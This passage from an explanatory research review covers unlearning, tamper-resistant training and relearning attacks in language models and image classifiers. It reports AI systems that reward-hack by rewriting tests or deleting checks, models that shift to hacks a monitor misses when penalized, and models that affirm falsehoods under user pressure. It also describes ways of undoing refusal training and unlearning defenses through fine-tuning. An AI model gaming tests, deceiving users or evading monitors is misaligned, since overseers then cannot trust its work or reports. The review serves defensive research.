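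Rosati and colleagues argue that no defense that works by raising curvature can avoid this. Under fairly standard assumptions, including bounded inputs and activation functions that don't amplify their input much, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit.

Two experiments measured the cost. The first modified a single layer of the ELM model and kept the learning rate fixed. The table shows the result after the modified layer was split.

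| Multiplier | Layers added | Multiplier left per layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 1 | 316 | Above 60% on WMDP biology after 130 steps |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 1,000 | Diverged |
| 10⁶ | 2 | 100 | Reached 60% after 100 steps |
| 10⁹ | 2 | 1,000 | Diverged |
| 10⁹ | 3 | 178 | Above 60% after 30 steps |

Relearning succeeded whenever the remaining multiplier was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. The knowledge came back after changes that did not alter the model's outputs, which again shows that SpecDef had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it.

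The second experiment modified all layers of SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained to refuse harmful requests. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning undid the refusals. With SpecDef, the researchers had to make the modified model about 4 times larger to undo them at a multiplier of 10⁵, 6 times larger at 10⁶ and 10 times larger at 10⁷. At the largest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

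The theorem only requires k to grow with the logarithm of M, but the cost grew faster here than that would suggest. The researchers attribute this to moderate singular values in many consecutive layers, which multiply together and destabilize training again. A tenfold increase is a nuisance for someone with a small model and might be an obstacle for someone with a large model and little money, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group. SpecDef may be more useful against accidents. The researchers mention reward hacking as one possible use, but they did not test it, and SpecDef would block all further training, not only the harmful kind.

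### Searching for high curvature by training

A developer might hope to avoid the weakness of SpecDef by training a model until its loss is sharply curved, so that there is no inserted layer to find and merge. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tested this idea on a two-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits. They trained the network to minimize

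change in outputs − λ × sharpness

where sharpness is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and λ sets how much it counts. They tried 29 values of λ with three learning rates each.

No run produced weights that were both much sharper and faithful to the original outputs. Such weights exist, since multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant produces them, much as SpecDef does. Rewarding the sharpness of only the first layer, or of a random 10% or 50% of the weights, didn't help, and neither did rewarding distance from the starting weights instead of sharpness. Sakamoto and colleagues consider the approach self-defeating because the developer has to rely on optimization to find weights where optimization fails.

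This result comes from one small network and one optimizer, and total sharpness differs from the condition number. Training can change curvature to some extent, as it did with BECON and the penalties of Zheng and colleagues. But in deep networks those penalties raised the harmful task's condition number by factors of between 2 and 21, while rescaling by 1,000 in the example with two weights raised the condition number to 10¹². The two figures come from different Hessians, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that extreme resistance is far easier to construct than to train. This is relevant to whether a model could acquire such resistance during ordinary training.

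Sakamoto and colleagues also tested how rescaling affects different optimizers. They took two 64 × 64 matrices whose product had to match a target, multiplied one by 100 and divided the other by 100. They prove that the condition number grows at least as fast as the fourth power of this factor, as it did in the hand calculation. Plain SGD diverged at the two higher learning rates and stalled far from the solution at the lowest. Adam converged at all three, though more slowly than without rescaling. Adam's success at a factor of 100 is consistent with the much larger multipliers that SpecDef needed.

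Their own method, DLR-Lock, changes the architecture so that training takes more memory or computation. It replaces each MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes every token separately, with a chain of about 140 thin layers trained to produce the same outputs. Someone who only runs the model can discard the intermediate results, but someone who trains it has to store or recompute them. When the researchers fine-tuned a locked Qwen3-0.6B on encyclopedia text, it took 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the unlocked model took to reach the same loss. Counting the recomputation, it needed at least 6.4 times as much computation. It never reached the unlocked model's best loss.

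Splitting layers doesn't undo this, because it comes from the length of the chain. An attacker can train ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains, but that takes about as much compute as the locking did. The developer's imitation is also imperfect, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.3% to 36.8% for the model with 0.6 billion weights and from 73.0% to 58.1% for one with 8 billion.

DLR-Lock is also meant to obstruct relearning, but it may remove more of the underlying behavior than SpecDef does. It trains the new chains only on ordinary web text, first to reproduce the outputs of the old MLPs and then to match the predictions of the whole original model. In the small networks that Kodama and colleagues examined, training a new network to imitate the old one on data without the rule removed the rule. If a developer locked a corrected coding model this way, some of what produced the cheating might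 not be copied into the chains. It might also survive, since DLR-Lock copies the model layer by layer and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test whether a suppressed behavior carries over.

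## Unlearned image classifiers compared with models that never saw the data

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied relearning in small image classifiers because they could train a comparison model that never learned what a correction was meant to remove. Researchers rarely have such a model for large language models.

### A known right answer

If a developer wants a classifier to unlearn 500 training images, the right result is the model that the same training would have produced without them. The developer can get that model by retraining from scratch on the remaining images. Training the ResNet-18 classifier in this study, which has about 11 million weights, took around three hours on a single graphics card. Retraining takes too much compute to be a practical unlearning method for most models, but here it provides a standard for judging methods that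 need less.

Studies of hazardous knowledge have no model that never saw the data to use as a standard. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that there is no sharp line between dangerous and ordinary biology, and that nobody can list every document that contributed to a model's knowledge of either. A language model may also infer a forbidden fact from permitted ones, which isn't a failure of unlearning. Even with a complete list, researchers would need the original training data to retrain the model without those documents. *FIT to Forget* (2026) cites the lack of a pretraining corpus as the reason for using stand-ins, which are models fine-tuned on synthetic data with and without the part to be forgotten.

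After the same fine-tuning, the unlearned classifier should do no better on the forgotten images than one retrained without them.

### Choosing images that a model has to memorize

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the airplane images in one version and 500 images from all classes in another.

A model that has seen thousands of other airplanes will recognize a typical airplane whether or not it trained on that picture. When the forget set contained typical or randomly chosen images, the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was nothing to relearn. The researchers therefore chose the images with the lowest published scores for how consistently models classify them. The retrained model classified just under half of these atypical airplanes correctly, so a model that does much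 better has probably memorized them.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared nine existing unlearning methods and simple baselines, and tested TAR as an additional step. The methods intervene at different points:

- SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's predictions.
- Circuit Breakers does the same to its internal activations.
- Random Relabeling trains on the forgotten images with a new random label at every step.
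- Catastrophic Forgetting never uses the forgotten images. It keeps training on the retain set while weight decay pulls all weights toward zero.

The researchers ran each method for 100 passes over the data, then fine-tuned the resulting models for 10 passes on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images. They measured accuracy only on forgotten images left out of this fine-tuning.

### Recovery without any forgotten images

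After unlearning, many of the models classified about 50% of the atypical airplanes correctly, close to the retrained model's accuracy. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains no forgotten images, raised several of them to nearly 100%, including the models treated with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling. The retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

This is stronger evidence than the recovery of TAR and RepNoise models after training on harmless data, because stray biology text or practice in complying could partly explain that recovery. Here, the retrained model received the same images and gained no accuracy from them, so the extra accuracy of the unlearned models must have come from their earlier training on the forgotten images. The unlearning methods had suppressed what the models memorized without removing it from the weights.

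SCRUB's recovery was a little weaker when the researchers fine-tuned the model on test images it had never trained on instead of the retain set. Fine-tuning on the old training data seems to help a model recover what it had learned alongside those data.

A membership inference attack, a standard privacy check, did not detect the problem. The attack uses a model's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in its training data, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The simple version used in this study was right 51.6% of the time against the SCRUB model and 52.2% against the retrained one, so by this measure SCRUB had erased the images as well as retraining had. A more elaborate attack might have found a difference.

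TAR added no resistance when the researchers applied it after SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or a third method. The model was much smaller than the ones TAR was built for, and the task was different, so this failure is weak evidence of how TAR performs on language models.

### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable models' weights had hardly changed from the original model's. To test this, they measured the *L2 distance* between the two sets of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the original weights are (1, 2, 2) and the new ones are (1, 5, 6), the differences are 0, 3 and 4, and the distance is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5.

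SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling moved the weights only a short distance. Catastrophic Forgetting and a related method, L1 Sparse, moved them farther and resisted relearning better. Both penalize large weights directly, while the other three target only the model's outputs or activations. A small change in the weights can be enough to alter outputs or activations, and further training can easily reverse that change.

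### Linear mode connectivity

The other property concerns the models that lie between the original and the unlearned one. One can create them by mixing the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × original weights + t × unlearned weights

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one model to the other. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the *error barrier* as the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two models. If the barrier is about zero, the models are *linearly mode connected*.

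Take a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should return the input unchanged, with the loss (a × b − 1)²/2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give a loss of zero. Halfway between them lies (1.5, 0.75), where the product is 1.125 and the loss is about 0.008, so there is almost no barrier. The weights (−1, −1) also give a loss of zero, but halfway between them and (1, 1) lies (0, 0), where the model returns 0 for every input and the loss is 0.5. (All of these models compute the same thing, so distance and barriers can also arise where nothing has been lost, which matters if developers start aiming for them.)

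A high barrier separated the retrained classifier from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the SCRUB model and the original, which may be why fine-tuning on the retain set was enough for recovery. If every model on the line between them does well on the retained images, nothing in that training stops the weights from drifting back toward the original. Kodama and colleagues had seen recovering models retrace almost exactly this kind of path in the small networks with readable weights.

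### Pushing the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues turned these observations into three unlearning methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) trains on the retain set while raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and the current model, which creates a barrier.

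With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. It damages everything the model has learned, and fine-tuning then restores only what the model can relearn from the retain set. Weight Distortion is therefore something like partial retraining, which suggests that the distance here came with real removal.

The two distance-based methods resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier than the others, but it moved the weights less and was less resistant. The researchers conclude that distance predicted resistance more reliably than barrier size. The table compares Weight Distortion with Catastrophic Forgetting on the atypical airplanes.

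| Method | Passes of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten images after unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% |

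The biggest advantage of Weight Distortion is speed. One pass gave nearly the same resistance to relearning as a hundred. A hundred passes of unlearning took about two and a half hours, long enough that a developer might as well retrain the model.

Weight Distortion didn't match the retrained model. Fine-tuning raised its score by 9 to 18 points but left the retrained model at about 50%. Some of that gain may come from general repair of the model, because its accuracy on ordinary test images also rose, from 84.5% to 90.1% in the version with one pass. Some may come from memory that the noise had not destroyed. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

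The ranking of the methods was less stable than the main result. On ResNet-34, a classifier with almost twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when the researchers reused their earlier settings. CBFT, which had done poorly on CIFAR-10, resisted well on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from a single run, which is probably adequate for a jump from 50% to nearly 100%, but less so for differences of a few points between methods.

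### The same comparison in language models

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion weights, using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Because no real text mentions these authors, fine-tuning a model on only some of them gives a reference that has never seen the rest. The researchers measured *extraction strength*, which is close to 0 if a model can't complete a forgotten answer on its own and 1 if it needs no help.

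In the smaller model, one pass of training on retained authors raised the extraction strength of the RMU version from 0.11 to 0.41, while the reference stayed at 0.06. When the training data also included the forgotten authors, RMU reached 0.74 and the reference 0.07. The larger RMU model recovered less from retained authors alone, rising from 0.05 to 0.12, but reached 0.76 with the forgotten authors included. So the main result on images seems to carry over to language models, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

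The training settings matter even when there is a reference model for comparison. With plain SGD, neither the RMU model nor the reference recovered anything. Ten passes with AdamW brought the RMU model to almost 1, but they also brought the reference to 0.37, because the reference was learning the forgotten answers for the first time.

The two weight-space predictors, distance and linear mode connectivity, did not transfer well. Across 30 unlearned models that still worked properly, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Excluding the models treated with the researchers' own pruning method weakened the correlation to −0.10. Linear mode connectivity did not help predict resistance either, because the barrier was zero for all but one of the methods the researchers checked, including methods that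 differed widely in resistance.

One reason may be that the distance between the original model and one that never saw the data differs between the two cases. The retrained classifier was far from the original because both were trained from random weights for 300 passes. The TOFU reference and its original were both briefly fine-tuned from the same pretrained Llama model, and they were only 3 to 5 units apart. Pruning methods moved the weights by more than 80 units, many times farther than removal required. A model can also move far without unlearning much. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, its weights moved about 404 units, but its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

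Like connectivity to the original model, connectivity to the retrained model isn't a reliable guide. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found that most unlearned models had no smooth straight path to the retrained one, with NPO as the exception. Yet in tests by Chen and colleagues, the smaller NPO model's extraction strength rose from 0.13 to 0.33 when training included the forgotten authors.

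Low recovery can also be a sign of damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that recovered little hazardous knowledge in retraining because their general abilities had already collapsed. Comparison with a model that never saw the data also helps here. If the unlearned model relearns much more slowly, damage or obstruction is a more likely explanation than removal alone.

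### Behaviors without a list of examples

Atypical images are an unusually favorable case, because hardly anything else in the training data teaches a model to classify them. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore entire unlearned image classes by retraining only the classifier's last layer on artificial data. This worked on several unlearned models, but a model that never saw the class can also learn it to some extent, using features it learned from other classes. The researchers therefore treat recovery as strong evidence of something left behind only when an unlearned model recovers the class better than a model that never saw it. Only some of the unlearning methods produced models that did.

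A general behavior is probably more like a class of images, or even a typical image, than an atypical one. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to unlearn deception in two language models with 32 billion weights. The models answered factual questions correctly when asked neutrally, but often affirmed a falsehood when, for instance, they were instructed to agree with the user. Nobody could list the training examples responsible, so the researchers built their forget set from the models' own deceptive answers. Their method reduced deception on new questions from over 50% to under 3%, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could bring most of it back.

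Tang and Khanna used questions on which the original model had not given in to pressure as a substitute for a model that had never deceived. The same kind of fine-tuning induced deception much less readily on these questions than on those where the original model had given in. This suggests that the unlearned model had kept part of the old behavior. But the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. For example, the original model may have resisted pressure on some questions because it was surer of the answers, in which case deception on those questions would be harder to induce in any model.

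This is the closest of these experiments to reward hacking, but applying it there is still an extrapolation. A coding model that rewrites its tests may have learned to do so from rewarded attempts, text about testing, and its general skill at editing files. Removing only the rewarded attempts would not give a true reference model, because a model in reinforcement learning produces its own training data and would have produced different attempts later without those. The developers could instead return to a copy from before the cheating began and train it where it can't edit the tests. That model would never have been rewarded for this cheat, but it would also differ from the corrected model in everything else it learned from then on.

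## Models built without the capability

A developer can try to build a model whose weights don't hold an unwanted capability, instead of correcting a model that already has it. Researchers have done this by filtering the training data, copying a corrected model into new weights, and confining the unwanted behavior to weights that they then delete. None of these methods makes the capability impossible to learn, so the fair comparison is again with a model that never had it.

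### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and kept text about dangerous biology out of some of the training data. Their filter searches each document for 6,178 technical terms drawn from papers on hazardous biology. Over 90% of the documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, selects which of the others to drop. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute used for training.

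A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document with at least two of the terms, which came to about 8% of the pretraining documents. In tests on labeled documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers found no loss in the model's ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, whereas the scores of a model treated with Circuit Breakers quickly recovered.

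SpecDef produced stronger resistance without removing anything, so these results alone don't show that the knowledge is missing. The better evidence is that most of the text that could have taught the models the material was never in their training data.

The fine-tuning tests used a single learning rate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used the fastest learning rate for each model and still found an advantage for filtering. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with the unwanted tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as one unlearned with RMU. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

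O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

### How an ignorant model scores

The strictly filtered model scored 39.9% on the WMDP biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the difference comes from flaws in the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For 32% of the questions, three other language models all picked the right answer without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues scored these questions separately.

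| Training data | All questions | Answerable from the options alone | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Word list and classifier in the final phase | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Word list only | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

When the researchers removed the options from the prompt and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer separately, the filtered models' accuracy fell to chance.

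A model without the relevant knowledge can thus score about 40% on the full test, while many unlearned models score between 25% and 30%. Missing knowledge alone probably does not explain such low scores, because a model that had only lost some facts should still be able to guess from the options. A score near 25% suggests that unlearning has also disrupted how the model handles such questions. TAR's garbled answers to harmless biology questions fit this explanation.

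Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to use them. In another test, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

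Filtering may also be a poor way to prevent reward hacking. In earlier studies, models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training if toxic and otherwise harmful text had been filtered out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned some of these filtered models and found no consistent gain in resistance. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for *propensities*, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Cheating on tests is closer to a propensity. Concluding that filtering can't prevent it would be an extrapolation, but a coding model can discover during reinforcement learning that rewriting a test earns reward, even if it has never read about doing so.

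### Copying a corrected model into new weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model behave exactly as if it lacked a capability is enough to remove that capability. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher.

In one experiment, a small language model with 100 million weights was trained on English and Korean text, and the goal was to remove its Korean. The ideal result was a model of the same design trained only on the English text. This ideal model served as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a model that started from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's predictions on English and Korean text almost perfectly.

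The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual student relearned the language quickly, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the teacher. An arithmetic experiment that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction gave the same result.

Two models can give nearly identical outputs and differ greatly in how fast they relearn. The bilingual model probably needed only a small change to its weights to imitate a model without Korean. The other student started with no Korean in its weights and could learn little from the teacher's outputs. It also didn't relearn more slowly than the teacher, so obstruction is an unlikely explanation.

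Developers rarely have an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues instead used models treated with ordinary unlearning methods. Fresh students of these models relearned much more slowly than the models themselves, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, and its student resisted relearning less than the students of better teachers did.

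Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper version with three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights. The damaged copy is the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's outputs until it has regained most of the abilities worth keeping.

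The formula for the damage is

student weights = (1 − α) × teacher weights + α × β × noise

where α sets how far the weights move toward noise and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight. The experiments agree, since α affected resistance much more than β did. (Weight Distortion, the method that added noise to image classifiers and then repaired them, rests on a similar idea.)

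Lee and colleagues measure robustness as the share of the gap that UNDO closes between unlearning alone and training on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. A robustness of 0 means the model resists relearning no better than with unlearning alone, and 1 means it matches the filtered model. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

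The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tested it with seven kinds of retraining. It relearned the WMDP material more slowly than the same model after unlearning alone, but it lost about 5 points on MMLU, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lost performance. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little repair, because they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data, compared with 20–35% in the smaller experiments. This explanation is plausible but untested, so the evidence that UNDO comes close to true absence is limited to small models.

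Nobody in these experiments distilled away a habit of cheating, so applying the results to reward hacking is an extrapolation.

### Confining a behavior to weights that can be deleted

*Gradient routing* restricts which weights learn from which examples. Unwanted examples update only a chosen group of weights. After training, the developer deletes this group and whatever the model learned there.

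*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used gradient routing in pretraining. The model needed as many fine-tuning steps as a strictly filtered one to regain the unwanted knowledge. It was also slightly worse at general knowledge, so the researchers repeated the test with models matched on general knowledge. The routed model then needed about as many steps as a weakly filtered one, though for roughly the first 100 steps it resisted relearning better than the strictly filtered model. The paper attributes this resistance to "structural interference" with relearning. If so, the method may obstruct relearning as well as remove knowledge, because missing knowledge alone shouldn't make a model relearn more slowly than one that hardly saw the material.

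Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained model and adds two equal groups of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a monitor checks each of the model's attempts for hacks. A flagged attempt updates only the neurons that will be deleted, at double strength so that the total push toward the behavior stays the same. Any other attempt updates both groups. For part of the training, the model also practices with only the neurons it will keep, usually on problems it can't hack.

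The monitor doesn't affect the reward. This is meant to avoid a common problem with penalties, which can teach a model to use hacks that the monitor misses.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target number. It returned both a solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor caught tests rewritten to pass automatically but missed other hacks, such as deleting the check that each number appears exactly once. The starting model, which had already learned some hacking from examples, hacked in 4.7% of its attempts.

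With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using the detectable hack but deleted the check in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, it used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts while both groups of neurons were active. After Ward and colleagues deleted one group, the total hack rate was 1.6%. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model. The low hack rate depended on routing, since a model trained with the same neurons but no routing still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

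The deletion also reduced hacking on programming problems from another source, from 39.6% of attempts to 9.9%, close to the starting model's 11.5%.

In a larger experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. The GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, even when the prompt told it to cheat. The untrained Qwen3-32B and a model trained only on the honest sessions each cheated on about 30% of them.

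This result came from a single training run, but if it holds up, a failure to learn hacking cannot fully explain it. A model that had learned no hacking from the sessions should cheat about as often as one that never saw any. The original weights are frozen, so they still hold whatever allowed the untrained model to cheat when told to. The added neurons seem to suppress that ability, and further training might bring it back.

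Ward and colleagues also report failures. In one version of a sorting task, almost all of the model's attempts were hacks, so it had few honest ones to learn from, and a penalty worked slightly better. Useful skills can also end up in the deleted neurons. Without the separate practice for the remaining neurons, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six small test environments. GRAFT can also leave hacks in place if the hacks the monitor misses have little in common with the ones it catches.

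The main experiments did not test relearning, so it's unclear how fast the hacking would return if someone rewarded it again. The starting model would be a natural comparison, as would the model that Ward and colleagues trained only on problems that can't be hacked.

### The filtered model that would not train

Rosati and colleagues found what looks like obstruction in the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. They retrained it on WMDP biology questions and tested it on others from the same benchmark. At one learning rate, its score rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% after 510 steps. When they kept that learning rate but averaged each gradient over many more questions, which makes it steadier, the score passed 60% in about 200 steps. They suggest that models trained on filtered data might have obfuscated gradients, and they report that optimizers that use curvature easily undid the resistance.

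If they are right, some of the resistance of filtered models does not come from missing knowledge. But ordinary learning could produce the same results. The original run used batches of 6 questions and went through its 1,020 training questions three times, processing about 3,060 in total. The steadier run combined ten batches of 16 for each update. If its 200 steps were updates, it processed about 32,000 questions, ten times as many, and the extra training could explain the higher score. If each batch of 16 counted as a step, it processed 3,200, and steadier gradients would be the more likely explanation.

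The result at a higher learning rate makes noise a less convincing explanation. When Rosati and colleagues tripled the rate and kept the small batches, the model passed 60% after about 126 steps. They also note that the unfiltered model from the same project doesn't train effectively at rates below the one that failed, so that rate was at the bottom of the usable range for this kind of model, regardless of its training data.

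The model may also have learned little biology. In 126 steps, it saw about 750 questions, less than one full pass through the training set. Suppose it learned to pick the right answer in the 32% of questions where the options give it away, and still scored 34.7% on the rest. Its score would be about 0.32 × 100 + 0.68 × 34.7 ≈ 56%, without any new knowledge of biology. Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect with questions about invented authors. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on deliberately false biology text often raised their filtered models' scores, and they suspect that this training helped the models exploit such shortcuts. Shortcuts may also explain why the same model resisted 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers but not a short run on test questions.

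Noisy gradients wouldn't prove masking either. The gradients from six questions about unfamiliar facts may point in different directions, so a model that lacks the knowledge could benefit from larger batches too. Masking also requires a hidden weakness, and here the knowledge may not be there. Unlike TAR's outer loop, the filtering process didn't reward the model for being hard to fine-tune, though masking can arise by accident.

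Ordinary learning therefore seems the more likely explanation. Researchers could test this directly by teaching the filtered and unfiltered models the same invented facts, using the same batches and learning rates. If the filtered model learned them just as fast, it would have no general difficulty with training. To look for obstruction specific to biology, they could use invented facts about biology and score both models on questions whose options don't give away the answer.

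## Weight and representation tests for telling obstruction from removal

The filtered *Deep Ignorance* model may have trained slowly because it lacked the knowledge or because something obstructed its training. A single relearning curve can't distinguish between these explanations for any model. Researchers can learn more by changing how they retrain a model, examining its weights and gradients, and looking for the knowledge in its activations. Most of these tests need a comparison model, preferably one that never learned the material.

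### Changing the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues retrained nine unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP biology questions at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine had not reached 60% after 510 steps. At a rate eight times higher, all nine reached 60% in 30 to 90 steps on average.

The table shows the average number of steps taken to reach 60% for the undefended model and three of the nine methods. GradDiff, one of the three, trains a model to predict hazardous text badly and other text well.

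| Model | Score before retraining | Lowest rate | Five times higher | Thirty times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| NPO | 28% | Still at 51% after 510 | 66 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Still at 44% after 510 | 223 (runs varied widely) | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | Still at 31% after 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the highest learning rate, the TAR model recovered the knowledge in only 66 steps, during which it saw about 400 questions. It was tested on other questions, so it could not simply have memorized the answers. At the lowest rate, the knowledge seemed to have been removed almost completely.

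These numbers measure new learning as well as recovery. The undefended model started at 48%, so even a model that had lost nothing had to learn something new to reach 60%, perhaps how to exploit the test's shortcuts. A model that never had the knowledge could learn the same things. The closest available comparison is the filtered model, which needed about 126 steps at the highest rate, more than any of the nine unlearned models. That suggests the unlearned models had kept some knowledge, but the filtered model also differs from Llama in its design and the rest of its training.

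### Singular values and gradients

Rosati and colleagues checked whether the earlier defenses had accidentally enlarged the model's singular values, which SpecDef does on purpose. In each layer, the singular values were close to the undefended model's, and none exceeded about 15. The earlier defenses therefore don't work by enlarging singular values, although they could still obstruct training in another way.

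The defended models' gradients were often larger than the undefended model's at the start of retraining, as Qi and colleagues had also found with TAR. In the runs where RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff resisted relearning, the gradients then became very small and the loss stopped falling.

The researchers suggest that these defenses make the loss flat only for harmful data. Suppose a layer stretches its input tenfold in one direction and shrinks it to a tenth in another, so its singular values are 10 and 0.1. A later weight multiplies the layer's output. If the activations on hazardous text lie along the first direction, the curvature for that weight is 10² = 100. If a defense turns them to lie along the second, the curvature is 0.1² = 0.01. The loss on hazardous text is now 10,000 times flatter, but the layer's singular values are unchanged. Raising the learning rate may not compensate enough,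 because the loss can still be steep in other directions.

This explanation is an inference from the gradients and from the tests below. A plateau could also occur because large early updates damaged the model, as Qi and colleagues suspect happened with TAR. However, Rosati and colleagues limited the length of the gradient and raised the learning rate gradually, which should have reduced such damage.

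### Raising the curvature on purpose

If flatness is the obstacle, making the loss slightly steeper should speed up relearning. SpecDef can do this with a small multiplier.

Take the model that multiplies its input by w = 1, and train it to return 2 for the input 1. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step of plain gradient descent closes 0.1% of the remaining gap, so closing 99.9% of it takes about 6,900 steps. Now replace w with a = 10 and c = 0.1. The output is the same, but the gradient for c is ten times larger than it was for w, and each change in c moves the output ten times as far. Each step now closes about 10% of the gap, and 66 steps are enough. (With Adam, which largely fixes the size of each step, the gain is closer to tenfold.)

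Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to 20 layers of each defended model, using a multiplier of 10. The RepNoise model, which had not reached 60% in 510 steps, then reached it in about 26. RMU went from over 510 steps to 23, and GradDiff from over 510 to 196. TAR's average score, however, reached only 51%, and at least one run diverged.
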